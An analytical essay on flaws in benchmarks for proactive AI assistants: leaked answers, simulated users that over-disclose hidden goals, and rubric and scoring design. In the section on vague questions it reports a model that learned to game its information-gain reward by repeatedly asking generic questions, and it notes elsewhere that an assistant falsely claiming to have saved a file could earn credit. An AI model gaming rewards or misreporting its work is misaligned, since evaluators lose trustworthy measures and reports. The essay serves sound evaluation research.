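Removing situations that models can guess may leave targets that are hard to guess only because they are arbitrary. In one example, an urban planner working on a park proposal cycles past a new skyscraper. The correct target is to draw ideas about sustainability from the skyscraper for the park, but several other openings would be just as sensible, including saying nothing to someone cycling on a busy street. Five models checked by majority vote that each target was the best one available, but they saw the proposed answer first.

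Harfi and colleagues are therefore right that this information would count as leakage under their rules. But it doesn't make target planning trivial, since the best model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 7.6 out of 10.

### Prompt examples that overlap the test

Worked examples in a prompt can leak answers if they resemble the test, even if the prompt doesn't mention the current scenario. Li and colleagues found this problem in their own system and measured its effect.

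Before AURA looks anything up, a language model estimates the gap between the user's literal question and what they probably need, on a scale from 0 to 1. A larger gap allows more look-ups. The prompt for this step includes worked examples, and the original ones overlapped with questions in the benchmark. Li and colleagues compared them with new examples that didn't overlap and with no examples at all, using 25 questions and three runs of each. The standard assistant in the table makes no such estimate:

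| Examples in the prompt | AURA | Standard assistant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 0.840 | 0.637 | +0.203 |
| Clean | 0.803 | 0.640 | +0.163 |
| None | 0.677 | 0.643 | +0.035 |

Replacing the overlapping examples lowered AURA's score by 0.037 and removed about a fifth of its original advantage. Removing all the examples lowered it much more and left a difference too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.44). Without examples, the average estimated gap fell from 0.589 to 0.476, and the number of estimates of at least 0.6 fell from 43 of 75 to 22. AURA then made too few look-ups to find what the user needed.

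Li and colleagues reasonably conclude that the examples mainly taught the model how large a gap to expect, and that the model wasn't just copying answers. With only 25 questions, the estimate of how much performance drops when the overlap is removed is rough.

A model can still learn from the clean examples that ordinary questions in this test tend to hide another need. That is fine for evaluating AURA, since the examples are part of the system, but in a benchmark that compares assistants it would be a hint about what the test measures. Designers could reasonably give that hint to every model or to none, but scores from the two versions wouldn't be comparable. Based on the evidence from AURA, a general hint may raise scores more than overlap with particular questions does.

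### Publishing the answers

ProactBench's public files include the hidden goals, the plans, the audit decisions, the stored dialogues and the rubrics. This lets outsiders check the scenarios for the faults described above, but developers may also include the answers in a later model's training data, intentionally or not. Harfi and colleagues suggest training models on the rubrics and grades, which would make the benchmark useless as a test of those models.

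This leak can't explain the published scores, because Harfi and colleagues ran the 16 models in April 2026 and dated their paper 2 May. For later models, the best check is to write new scenarios by the same method and keep them private. Suppose a new model beats an older one by 20 points on the public scenarios but by only 5 on the private ones. The older model's scores account for any difference in difficulty between the two sets, so the new model has probably learned some of the public answers.

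Cost shouldn't be much of an obstacle. Harfi and colleagues estimate that rerunning all the conversations would cost about $80 to $120 in fees, although that excludes writing and auditing new scenarios.

### Guessing the goal from part of the evidence

Researchers found a similar problem in tests of natural language inference, in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise supports the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier that saw only the hypothesis. It did well, even though the relationship between the two sentences should have been impossible to judge without the premise.

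The classifier succeeded because the people who wrote the hypotheses followed habits. One premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks on a loading dock. The contradictory hypothesis says she is "not" taking money for them, and the open one, which the premise neither supports nor contradicts, says she is selling them "to help provide for her family". Writers often turned a supported statement into an open one by adding a purpose, so the classifier could learn to associate purposes with that answer. In a latent-goal scenario, a stated purpose tends to reveal the answer directly, as the blunt cue does.

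Poliak and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, tested ten datasets with a model given only the hypothesis. On six of them, the model did significantly better than always choosing the most common answer. They recommended comparing every new model with a version given only the hypothesis, which is called a partial-input baseline.

Using language models to write the test doesn't solve the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found the same weakness in hypotheses written by three language models. Classifiers trained on one model's hypotheses also did much better on the other models' hypotheses than on human-written ones, which suggests that the models' writing shares some patterns. If so, Gemini may be a less independent check on GPT-5.4's scenarios than its different origin implies, and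 an assistant may be able to guess the sort of goal that GPT-5.4 tends to write.

Harfi and colleagues don't report a partial-input baseline, but it would be easy to adapt one to hidden goals. A designer would need a language model to act as a guesser and, for each scenario, a list with the recorded goal and several plausible rivals. The check could then go as follows:

1. Compare the wording of the goal with that of the request and each cue. Mark the shared words, and also any phrase that gives a purpose, such as "so that" or "to ask for".
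2. Show the guesser only the list of goals. If it picks the recorded goal too often, the list itself is at fault, perhaps because the real goal is longer and more specific than its rivals.
3. Add the surface request. If the guesser now finds the goal, the cues are unnecessary.
4. Show each cue without the others, first by itself and then with the request. If one cue is enough to reveal a goal that should require several, it is over-explicit.
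5. Show the request and all the cues. The guesser should now succeed, or the scenario may be hiding the goal too well.

Shuffling the goals each time prevents their order from affecting the result. The earlier illustrative figures for the store worker show roughly what a good scenario would look like. An ideal guesser who considered only the three goals in that calculation would give the intended one these probabilities:

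| What the guesser sees | Probability of the intended goal |
|---|---|
| Request only | 0.10 |
| Request and meeting | 0.24 |
| Request and weekly notes | 0.15 |
| Request and clean record | 0.21 |
| Request and all three cues | 0.65 |
| Request and blunt version of the meeting | 0.85 |

The blunt cue stands out even though it shares only one word with the recorded goal. Real results would be noisier. With four possible goals, a random guesser would get about 5 of 20 guesses right, and would get 10 or more right in only about one in 70 such tests. But repeated guesses from the same model tend to agree, so it is better to use several models from different families.

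This procedure needs only the scenario record, so a designer can run it before creating any dialogues. The cue-removal test comes later and grades assistants' help. Each can reveal problems that the other misses. For instance, a guesser might fail to name the store worker's goal from the request alone, while an assistant still passes with the cues removed by offering generic advice on presenting figures to a manager.

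A weak guesser may also miss leaks that a stronger assistant would exploit. The guessers should therefore be at least as capable as the models being tested, and designers should repeat the check as models improve. Designers don't have to discard every scenario that fails the check. *HypoNLI* (2020) describes splitting test items into easy and hard groups according to this kind of bias and comparing a model's scores on each. For hidden goals, the easy group would contain the scenarios that guessers solved from the request alone. An assistant that did well only on those would have shown little ability to use the cues.

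## How the simulated user gives the goal away

A scenario record can pass all these checks, and the simulated user can still reveal the goal during the conversation. Suppose the assistant sends the store worker a draft summary and asks, "Is there anything else I should know?" A simulated user with the hidden goal in its instructions may well answer, "Yes, I'm meeting my manager on Wednesday to ask for more responsibility." The record contained no over-explicit cue, but the simulated user added one in its reply. The assistant now has the answer to every later scored turn without having inferred anything or asked a good question.

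A simulated user *over-discloses* when it reveals more about the hidden goal than the scenario allows at that point. The risk is greatest in live conversations, where the assistant chooses its own questions.

### Why simulated users tell too much

A real store worker might not mention the promotion because it feels awkward, or because it never occurred to them that the assistant could help with it. A language model playing the worker has neither reason to hold back. Its instructions include the goal, and its developers have trained it to be helpful and get tasks done. When the assistant asks a vague question, the most helpful reply is to state the hidden goal.

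In *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied this tendency, which researchers call assistant bias. They took about 1,000 real conversations, hid the user's last message and had GPT-5 reconstruct it. A judge then scored the real and reconstructed messages on "information pacing", from 1 for giving all the context and constraints at once to 5 for giving only the immediate need. The real messages averaged 1.56 points higher. They were also shorter and more casual, but those gaps were smaller, at about 0.9 points each.

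In their main experiment, Jeong and colleagues looked for the bias inside a smaller model, Qwen 3.5 9B. They had the model write reflections on each of 720 conversations, some from the user's perspective and some from the assistant's. They then subtracted the average internal activations for the assistant reflections from those for the user reflections to get a direction they call the user role vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations as it writes, called steering, pushes the model towards the user's role. At a strength of 0.3, the added vector is 30% as long as the activation it modifies.

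They tested steering on 100 goals from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about tasks such as booking travel. The model had to write a user's opening message, with instructions to reveal the goal gradually:

| Steering strength | Information pacing | Average of all three style scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.30 | 1.47 |
| 0.1 | 1.64 | 1.78 |
| 0.2 | 2.17 | 2.08 |
| 0.3 | 3.08 | 2.85 |

Without steering, the model put nearly everything into its first message despite the instruction. Larger models may follow such an instruction better, but designers who rely on a single line in the prompt risk the same result.

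A well-paced message can still reveal the user's goal. "I want more responsibility on shifts" would score well because it is brief and casual and leaves out the background, but it states the store worker's entire goal. Jeong and colleagues found a sign of this problem in another set of 100 tasks, where they measured how much of each message matched the wording of the goal, on a scale from 0 to 1. As steering strength rose from 0.1 to 0.3, the messages got shorter, but the overlap rose from about 0.30 to 0.63.

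The bias may also get worse during a conversation. In 100 longer dialogues, the model's activations moved away from the user direction as the dialogue went on. If the model also becomes less discreet, over-disclosure would be most likely near the end, but Jeong and colleagues didn't measure that.

### Vague questions that collect the goal

An assistant can learn to exploit a talkative simulated user without anyone intending it. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports this behavior in a small model trained to ask questions for a customer-service agent. The tasks came from τ-bench, which tests agents on retail and airline requests. After each of the agent's actions, the small model could ask the customer a question or stay silent.

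The reward for a question depended on how much the customer's answer helped the model predict the customer's true goal:

reward = average log P(goal | conversation, question, answer) − average log P(goal | conversation)

The averages are over the tokens (words or parts of words) in a written statement of the goal. Staying silent earns 0. In one example, a customer wants to exchange sneakers and pay with a gift card. Asking whether they still want the grey leather pair tells the model nothing new and earns −0.05. Asking how they want to pay gets the gift card number and earns 0.65, so each token of the goal became about 1.9 times as likely on average (e^0.65 ≈ 1.9).

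This formula measures what the answer reveals, however poor the question. In preliminary experiments, Deng and colleagues instructed a standard simulated customer to reveal information gradually. When the model asked something like "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?", the customer responded by revealing the next part of the goal. The model soon learned to ask such questions repeatedly, which earned high rewards but didn't carry over to harder tasks that needed precise questions. Deng and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

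The instruction to reveal information gradually only meant that the model had to ask several times.

Deng and colleagues then wrote a stricter simulated customer for training. It answers vague questions with "No, that's all" or "Just do what I asked", or asks the model to be more specific. It gives details only in reply to specific, relevant questions. But they returned to the standard customer for the final tests, so any model could still benefit from a vague question there. The trained model had fewer chances to do so, since it asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training.

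A leak of this kind could easily go unnoticed in the success rate. The main agent in these experiments completed 15.4% of tasks with no questions and 18% when the customer explained everything at the start. Even a complete leak would therefore add only about 2.6 points, because the agent failed most tasks for other reasons. ATRBench, a benchmark by Wu and colleagues, tests whether assistants ask about preferences they will need later, and giving the assistants the relevant preference raised their accuracy by 62 to 77 points. A simulated user that revealed too much would raise scores far more there, and in any other test where the main difficulty is finding out what the user wants.

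### Keeping the secret from the simulated user

The surest way to stop a simulated user from revealing something is to leave it out of the user's instructions. *VitaBench 2.0* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark where assistants order food, book travel and arrange local services for 56 invented people. These people have more than 2,000 preferences between them, with the evidence in records of past conversations, searches and orders. The simulated user works from a to-do list and has no access to the preferences.

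In one task, a user asks for a coffee to stay alert in a meeting on the 26th. An earlier conversation shows that they can drink strong coffee in the morning but only low-caffeine coffee in the afternoon. The assistant has to remember this, notice that it doesn't know what time the meeting is, and ask. The simulated user then gives the answer that the scenario writers prepared, which is that the meeting is in the afternoon. It doesn't need any information about caffeine to answer.

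This design also prevents a less obvious leak, through the user's reactions. A simulated user that knew the preference would turn down a strong coffee and accept a weak one, so an assistant could find the right answer by trial and error. Chen and colleagues instruct their simulated user to judge a recommendation only against conditions stated in the request, such as quantity or price. If the recommendation doesn't meet one of these conditions, the user expresses dissatisfaction without giving a reason.

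The drawback is that the simulated user can mislead the assistant about its preferences. It is instructed to answer questions about them with phrases like "whatever" or "you decide". An assistant that remembered the caffeine problem and asked whether the user wanted a weaker coffee might be told that it didn't matter, which would leave the assistant with worse evidence than if it hadn't asked.

Chen and colleagues can withhold the preferences from the simulated user because the records contain the evidence. ProactBench can't withhold as much because its simulated user has to deliver the cues, so its Planner passes on instructions one turn at a time. If the Planner has mentioned only the store worker's meeting so far, a vague question from the assistant can't lead the simulated user to reveal the clean record. The simulated user can still give the goal away if an instruction explains what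 the meeting is for.

### Answering only a matching question

Other benchmarks give the simulated user the secret along with rules about when to reveal it. VagueBench, the benchmark in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, has the most detailed rules. In its sample prompt, the user has typed only "Palo Alto Japanese food". They want a restaurant recommendation for a business meal near University Avenue, at around $120 per person and preferably with a private room. The prompt lists each of these hidden items with trigger words and a prepared reply. The rules work like this:

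| The assistant's question | The simulated user's reply |
|---|---|
| Matches one item, even in other words | Gives that item |
| Matches several items | Gives all of them |
| Comes close to several but matches one | Gives only the matching item |
| Matches nothing | "I haven't decided yet", "you decide for me" or similar |
| Repeats an earlier question | Repeats the answer or says it has already mentioned it |

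The third rule leaves a small gap because a vague question can still reveal a hidden item. In the rule's example, "any requirements for your meal?" is treated as matching only the occasion, though nothing in the wording points to the occasion rather than the budget or the private room. The other rules limit the leak by preventing the same question from revealing a second item.

The second rule allows an assistant to ask about everything at once. VagueBench measures efficiency as the number of hidden items recovered per turn of questioning. A single message asking about purpose, area, occasion, budget and private rooms would score 5, although few people would like being asked so much at once. The best model averaged 0.87, so models evidently didn't do this often.

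The main weakness is that one model, GLM-5.1, sees the full list of hidden items, decides whether the assistant's question matches one, and writes the reply, all in a single step. No separate check stops it from disclosing too much. Two people reviewed 50 replies and largely agreed with a language model about which hidden items each reply had disclosed (Cohen's kappa of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect agreement). This shows that the benchmark counts disclosures accurately, but not whether the assistant's question justified them.

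*MultiVerse* similarly uses a "deliberately reticent" user, played by Gemini 3.5 Flash. In the family dinner task, the assistant has to suggest a new time to the user's husband, and only the user knows which time she prefers. The simulated user declines to answer questions about anything outside its list of hidden items.

The simulated user may also correct a wrong value, as long as the assistant can still change the action. The assistant could write "I'll suggest 7 pm" and learn the right time from the correction without asking anything. The rule is reasonable because real people also make such corrections. But a benchmark meant to distinguish good questions from lucky or careless guesses would have to record whether each piece of information came from a question or a guess.

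Human reviewers found no rule violations in 97 of 100 conversations with this simulated user. With a sample of that size, the true violation rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 8.5%. The paper contrasts this with the results of earlier audits:

| Simulated user | Conversations checked | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench's, retail | 50 | 40% |
| τ-bench's, airline | 100 | 47% |
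| τ²-bench's, telecom | Not stated | 16% |
| τ-Knowledge's, banking | 194 | 2% (only errors critical to the task) |
| *MultiVerse*'s | 100 | 3% |

τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, reports the first three figures and credits the lower telecom rate to tighter constraints on what the user can do. That explanation is plausible, and *MultiVerse* restricts its user even further, to clarifying the request. The rates aren't directly comparable, though, because the retail and airline figures include harmless mistakes. None of the figures separates over-disclosure from other errors, such as inventing a detail, but they do show that a designer shouldn't assume a simulated user follows its instructions.

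### Letting a separate component decide

ATRBench removes both the secret and the decision from the model that plays the user. In one of the examples by Wu and colleagues, a user avoids crowded or loud events but has never told the assistant. During the first phase of the test, the assistant handles everyday tasks and can ask whatever it likes. Each message it sends then goes through these steps:

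1. A language model called the Router decides whether the message asks about a standing rule, and extracts the question if so.
2. A second model, the Classifier, compares the question with the user's hidden rules.
3. If a rule matches, the user's reply contains a prepared answer, such as one about avoiding crowds. If none does, the reply contains a fixed phrase that deflects the question.
4. If the Router found no such question, the simulated user answers normally.

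The simulated user is given its background and the current task but none of the hidden rules, so an assistant can't extract a rule by repeatedly asking "Anything else?" The scored tasks come later, when the user is offline.

The design depends on the Router, which Wu and colleagues checked by hand on separate examples. If the Router fails to recognise a question about whether the user likes big concerts, the simulated user answers without access to the rule and may say it loves them. This would be worse than saying nothing, because the assistant would remember a preference that contradicts the correct answer.

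The Router also reads a private note from the assistant explaining why it is sending the message. The note can clarify the purpose of an ambiguous question, but it could also lead the Router to treat a vague question as a specific one.

The four designs differ mainly in what the simulated user knows:

| Benchmark | What the simulated user knows | What decides whether to disclose | Main remaining risk |
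|---|---|---|---|
| VitaBench 2.0 | The request and some prepared answers | The scenario writers, in advance | It denies having a preference |
| VagueBench | The full request and every hidden item | The same model, using trigger words | It says too much |
| *MultiVerse* | The goal and every hidden item | The same model, using general rules | It corrects a guess |
| ATRBench | Its background and the current task | The Router and Classifier | It contradicts a hidden rule |

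For a scenario like the store worker's, a designer could combine these methods. The simulated user would receive one cue at a time, and a separate component would store the goal and release a prepared answer if the assistant asked what the meeting was for. Another model could compare each draft message with the goal before it was sent to the assistant. That model would also need the assistant's question as input, because "I want more responsibility" is a leak after "Anything else?" but a fair answer to "What do you want from the meeting?"

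### Testing a simulated user before the benchmark runs

Designers can test a simulated user much as they test an assistant, by sending it questions for which they have already decided what it may reveal. For the store worker, after the meeting has come up, a set of probes might look like this:

| Probe | Acceptable reply |
|---|---|
| "What do you want to get out of Wednesday's meeting?" | The goal, if the test allows the assistant to ask for it |
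| "Who's going to read the summary?" | The manager, but not why |
| "Anything else I should know?" | No more than the next planned cue |
| "Are you hoping for a pay rise?" | "No", without naming the real goal |
| "Does anyone else want the extra shifts?" | "I don't know" |

The last probe is used later in the conversation, once the extra shifts are no longer secret. It tests whether the simulated user invents facts. The pay-rise probe tests for the kind of correction that *MultiVerse* allows.

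Someone who didn't write the scenario should then mark which hidden facts each reply reveals. This should give two error rates, one for how often the simulated user reveals something it shouldn't and one for how often it fails to answer a question it should. Both are needed because a user that always said "whatever" would have a perfect score on the first while failing to answer the assistant's legitimate questions.

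Even a low rate of over-disclosure can matter in a long conversation. If each vague question independently has a 5% chance of revealing the goal, an assistant that asks one on each of ten turns will learn the goal in about 40% of conversations (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). Ruling out a 5% rate with reasonable confidence takes about 60 vague probes with no leaks. The probes should cover terse and chatty users and both early and late turns, since a simulated user may disclose more as the conversation goes on.

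Deng and colleagues' experience suggests an even simpler check. A designer could write a dummy assistant that only asks "Is there anything else?" on every turn, then count how many hidden facts it collects. If it collects nearly as many as a good assistant, the benchmark can't show which assistants ask good questions.

### When the user tells too little

Making a simulated user more secretive can also spoil the test. Several of the deflections above are misleading, and an assistant that believes them will stop asking. When the strict customer says "No, that's all", it denies having any further requirements, and "no particular preference" is false for someone who wants a private room.

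The illustrative calculation for the store worker shows how much harm this can do. After all three cues, the intended goal, more responsibility, had a probability of 0.65. Suppose the assistant then asks whether the worker wants anything in particular from the meeting, and the worker says, "Not really." Suppose also that this reply has a likelihood of 0.1 if the worker wants more responsibility, 0.2 if they face a complaint and 0.8 if the report is routine. The probability of the intended goal falls to 0.24, and the routine report becomes the most likely explanation at 0.67. The intended goal can no longer be recovered from the evidence, so an assistant that reasons well will choose the wrong one. "Let's finish the summary first" would be a better deflection, because someone might say it whatever their goal was.

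A user who never volunteers anything also never supplies a detail that the assistant failed to ask for. In the *MultiVerse* tasks that require information from the user, 29.5% of attempts ended without any reply from the user, and only 4.7% of those succeeded, compared with 50.5% of attempts in which the user had replied. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol made more than 150 tool calls looking for information that only the user had. The assistants were partly at fault, since they had been instructed to ask for anything they couldn't find in the apps. But many real users would have offered a missing detail eventually, as the simulated user in *π-Bench* does.

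Steering can make a simulated user more realistic in some ways but too difficult in others. Jeong and colleagues compared simulated students with real ones in a maths-tutoring test. Strong steering raised the share of simulated students' messages that expressed doubt from 39.4% to 57.2%, compared with 33.7% for real students, and the share that contained mistakes from 12.7% to 24.7%, compared with 9.7%. It also raised the share that expressed misunderstanding from 3.6% to 18.9%, close to the 21.5% for real students.

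Jeong and colleagues also had the model read real eight-turn conversations and predict when the user would give up. With strong steering, it predicted that 67% of users would leave before the last turn, up from 48%, and that about 15% would leave after the first. A simulated user that left so early would do so before giving most of its cues.

A simulated user can be too helpful when asked a question and still volunteer too little. VagueBench's user never mentions its budget unprompted but answers every well-aimed question promptly and clearly. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* acknowledges that real people give partial answers, change the subject or refuse to elaborate, and that the improvements from its training method are therefore probably an upper bound.

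Designers could test how much the simulated user's behavior matters by running the same scenarios with several simulated users, such as one that volunteers a cue after three turns, one that waits for a question and one that gives only half an answer. If the ranking of the assistants changed with the user, a score from any single user would be weak evidence of which assistant is better at working out what people want.

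## Rubrics built from anticipated subtasks

A benchmark needs criteria for which replies deserve credit, even when the simulated user discloses exactly the right facts. The hidden goal is too general to provide them, so ProactBench's Planner bases its criteria for each scored turn on the anticipated subtasks in the scenario record.

### From the store worker's goal to three grades

Harfi and colleagues give the store worker's goal and cues but no rubric, so the rubric below is a constructed example. It applies to a turn midway through the conversation, when the worker has mentioned the meeting and the clean record but not the weekly notes.

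The designer starts by listing the help that a good assistant might think of if it knew the goal, then keeps only what the disclosed cues justify:

| Possible help | Keep it for this turn? |
|---|---|
| Pick out the shifts on which the worker solved register problems alone, to raise at the meeting | Yes, the meeting and the record together support it |
| Put the points in order for a 15-minute conversation | Yes, for the same reason |
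| Find examples in the weekly notes | No, the worker hasn't mentioned any notes |
| Write the request for more responsibility | Give credit for it, but don't require it |
| Add a chart to the summary | No, this only improves what the worker openly asked for |

Writing the request is the hardest item to decide. In the earlier illustrative calculation, the intended goal had a probability of 0.55 given the meeting and the record. At that probability, an assistant has good reason to help the worker prepare for the meeting but also to hesitate before drafting a request the worker may not want to make. A rubric that required the exact goal would penalise this hesitation.

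The remaining items share a principle, which is that the worker could use the clean record to make a case at the meeting. The designer can then write the grades around it:

| Grade | Criterion | Constructed reply |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | Connects the record to the meeting and offers new help with using it there | "Open Wednesday's meeting with the shifts where you fixed the register yourself." |
| Partial | Helps with the meeting but ignores the record, or the reverse | "Bring a printed copy on Wednesday and stick to two or three points." |
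| Fail | Only improves the summary, repeats the cues, makes a general offer or invents a fact | "The summary's ready. Good luck on Wednesday!" |

Under this rubric, advice on answering a complaint would get partial credit because it accounts for the meeting but overlooks the record, which makes a complaint unlikely. Asking "Do you want to use those shifts to ask for anything on Wednesday?" would pass because it addresses something the cues imply but the worker hasn't said.

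### Why the criteria come before the reply

In ProactBench, the Planner decides whether to score a turn and commits to the rubric before the assistant answers. A judge who wrote the criteria after reading a fluent reply could easily justify its suggestions as what the user needed. The Planner can also use only the cues disclosed so far, so it can't penalize an assistant for ignoring notes the user hasn't mentioned yet.

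Harfi and colleagues' rubrics state a principle and leave the format open. The streetscape rubric, for example, states a principle about the risks of the coordinator's absence. If it had required a coordination log instead, GPT-5.5 would have passed by suggesting one, even though its reply didn't address the schedule. An assistant that warned about the deadline in a single sentence would have failed.

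The Planner doesn't always meet this ideal. For the terse hatchback message, the principle is that loading the car justifies "a packing-list forward step", which comes close to naming the expected answer. Anyone reading it literally might fail a reply that suggested leaving early to avoid traffic.

The judge must also quote the reply when it gives a grade, so that anyone can check that the words are there and see which part of a long answer earned the credit. Quotations are less useful for justifying a fail, because they can't prove that something is missing. In one dialogue about food, a user said that their packed food kit was going into a camera backpack that night. GPT-5.5 congratulated them and repeated the rule they had agreed on for choosing between a burrito and a ration. The judge failed this reply for adding nothing new, and a reader has to read all of it to confirm that.

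### Three bars and partial credit

ProactBench sets a high bar for emergent and critical turns, where the help must address a need that the user has not signalled. The bar for recovery turns is moderate. The user has already finished the main task, so the assistant only has to add something useful for what comes next. For the store worker, the difference might look like this (again, the criteria are constructed):

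| Type of turn | Bar | What would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent, after the meeting comes up | High | Adapting the summary for a 15-minute conversation |
| Critical, after the meeting and the record | High | Helping the worker use the record to make a case |
| Recovery, after "Done, printing it tonight" | Moderate | One specific next step, such as marking the register fixes to mention |

The emergent criterion doesn't mention responsibility because the meeting alone isn't enough to infer it.

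Harfi and colleagues describe the moderate bar in two ways. In their instructions to the Planner, a reply needs only to add "ANY forward-looking value", but in their summary of the rubric, it must link to a specific earlier detail. The judge seems to have applied the stricter version. One failed reply, from Llama-3.2-8B, tells a traveller to check the weather forecast and consider insurance, which looks ahead but would suit almost any trip. Another, from Qwen3-1.7B, restates the contents of what looks like the store worker's summary and says that the summary is ready to send.

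With a pass worth 1, partial credit 0.5 and a fail 0, the weighted score is

score = (passes + 0.5 × partials) / scored turns

An assistant that earned partial credit on every turn would score 0.5, the same as one that passed half the turns and failed the rest. Users might find these assistants very different, so it helps that Harfi and colleagues also report the share of passes. The two measures can rank models differently. On emergent turns, Qwen3.5-397B passes slightly more often than Claude Opus 4.7 (72.9% against 72.1%), but Claude has the higher weighted score (78.6 against 76.9).

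### Labels and checklists in π-Bench

*π-Bench* gives no partial credit. GPT-5.4 plays the user. After each reply, it first checks which hidden intents the reply has specifically addressed, then whether the assistant has asked a targeted question about any that remain. A generic question like "Anything else?" doesn't count. If the assistant hasn't asked a targeted question, the user reveals one of the remaining intents.

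Suppose the store worker's task had five hidden intents. The assistant's first draft leaves out customers' names and follows a file-naming rule from an earlier session, which completes two. The assistant then asks whether to mark the shifts the worker handled alone, which counts as inferring a third. The worker has to volunteer the last two, which are a comparison with the store average and a larger font. The proactivity score is (2 + 1) / 5 = 0.6. Because the user reveals only one intent at a time, the assistant could still have earned credit for the font after hearing about the comparison.

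GPT-5.4 checks for completed intents under instructions to "fully trust the assistant's wording" and not to verify facts beyond the files supplied with the reply. An assistant that falsely reported saving the file under the right name could therefore get credit for proactivity.

The separate completeness checklist, with 678 items across the 100 tasks, is meant to catch such failures. GPT-5.4 judges 510 of the items from a record of the session, and scripts check the other 168 against the assistant's tool calls. In one shopping task, a script confirms that the order went through, finds the order number and checks that the order contains two units of the right product.

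In the pharmacist's email task, Kimi K2.5 said it had no Gmail functions and asked how to send the message. The simulated user credited the model with inferring the intent to send the email directly, but the checklist score stayed low because the tool records showed no login or sent message. Without the checklist, the run would have looked much better than it was.

### Whether a question should earn as much as an action

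*π-Bench* gives completed and inferred intents equal credit because both show initiative, and because an assistant can address some needs directly but should ask about others. Needs do differ in this way, but the formula doesn't distinguish between the two kinds. If the file-naming rule is in an earlier session, asking about it makes the worker repeat themselves. The assistant should ask about the font size if nothing indicates it, since it could only choose the right one by luck.

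One way to test how much the equal credit matters is to give inferred intents a weight *w*:

proactivity = (completed + *w* × inferred) / all hidden intents

The five-intent example scores 0.6 with *w* = 1, 0.5 with *w* = 0.5 and 0.4 with *w* = 0. Applying the same weights to the published shares of each label gives these results, in percent, for five of the nine models:

| Model | *w* = 1 | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0 |
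|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 73.6 | 68.4 | 63.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8 | 66.2 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.1 | 63.0 | 56.8 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65.4 | 60.9 | 56.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52.6 | 48.4 | 44.3 |

All nine models keep the same order whatever the weight, although some gaps become tiny. Equal credit makes little difference to the ranking because the models ask about similar shares of the intents, but it could matter a great deal for a future model that asked about everything.

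The averaging method matters more. The table pools all the intents, whereas the official score averages over tasks. GPT-5.4 leads Qwen3.6 Plus by 67.0 to 64.0 on the official score. Qwen does better than GPT-5.4 on the pharmacist's tasks, and pooling gives those tasks more weight because they contain over a third of the intents.

A better scheme would have annotators mark whether the available evidence is enough to determine each intent. If it is, acting could earn full credit and asking could earn half. Otherwise, asking would earn full credit. This would take more work, but annotators already have to check that each intent is recoverable.

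### Good help that nobody foresaw

A list of anticipated subtasks can't include everything useful. A friend might suggest that the store worker check whether the shop has a vacancy for a shift lead, or ask a colleague to confirm how they handled the register problems. Advice to bring the colleague's account to the meeting would pass the constructed rubric, since it helps the worker use the record there. The suggestion about the vacancy would probably fail, even though knowing about one could make the request much more likely to succeed.

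Stating a principle reduces this problem because replies can satisfy it in ways the author didn't anticipate, but a principle can also be too narrow. Before finalizing a rubric, a designer could show the conversation to several people and to models from different families, and ask each what help they would offer. If several of them independently made the same suggestion and the cues supported it, that would be a strong reason to widen the criteria.

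Some good replies will still fail the rubric. Designers could have people read a sample of failed replies without the rubric and use the conversation to judge whether each one contains useful help. If this revealed a gap, the designers could revise the rubric and regrade every model. This wouldn't defeat the purpose of writing criteria in advance, as long as nobody revised a rubric to raise one particular model's score.

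### Passing without finding the goal

A reply can meet a rubric without identifying the user's main goal. An assistant might pass the constructed emergent turn by fitting the summary to a short meeting, without inferring why the meeting matters. The judge in ProactBench couldn't detect this because it is never given the hidden goal. Passing such a reply is often fair, since the cues may not yet support more than a local inference, and the user benefits either way. But while a high score then shows that the assistant draws useful conclusions from details, it doesn't show that the assistant works out what people ultimately want.

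Separate scores would help distinguish these abilities. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2026) introduced PROBE, a benchmark that gives an assistant around 79 emails, calendar events and documents belonging to a fictional professional. A few contain evidence of a problem that nobody has asked the assistant to solve, such as a missed deadline. The assistant has to find these items, identify the problem and choose the one action out of about 25 that resolves it.

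Each step gets its own score. The search score, F1, combines the share of selected documents that are relevant with the share of relevant documents that the assistant selected. The other two steps use the same three values as ProactBench:

| Score | Identifying the problem | Resolving it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every detail is right | The right action, with all the critical information filled in |
| 0.5 | The essential details are right, but some others are wrong | The right action, with most of the critical information |
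| 0 | An essential detail is wrong or missing | The wrong action, or critical information missing |

Pasternak and colleagues tested models from 2025, so the results are mainly useful for showing how the scores can diverge:

| Model | Finding documents (F1) | Identifying the problem | Resolving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
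| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.19 |

GPT-4.1-mini identified problems as well as GPT-5, but it found far fewer of the relevant documents and was half as good at resolving the problems. It may have guessed some of them from background information about the user. Pasternak and colleagues describe a similar gap among the strongest models and note that being "right for the wrong reasons" doesn't lead to workable solutions. DeepSeek-R1 lost most of its marks for identification because it described problems in general terms, yet it sometimes chose the right action. A single combined score would have hidden both patterns.

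A designer could adapt this to conversations without alerting the assistant. After the assistant gives a scored reply, the designer could copy the dialogue and, only in the copy, ask the same model what the user wants and which messages suggest it. In the store worker's scenario, the designer could then grade the evidence, the inferred goal and the help separately. The model might invent its explanation afterwards, so this would test whether it can identify the goal, not whether the goal influenced its reply.

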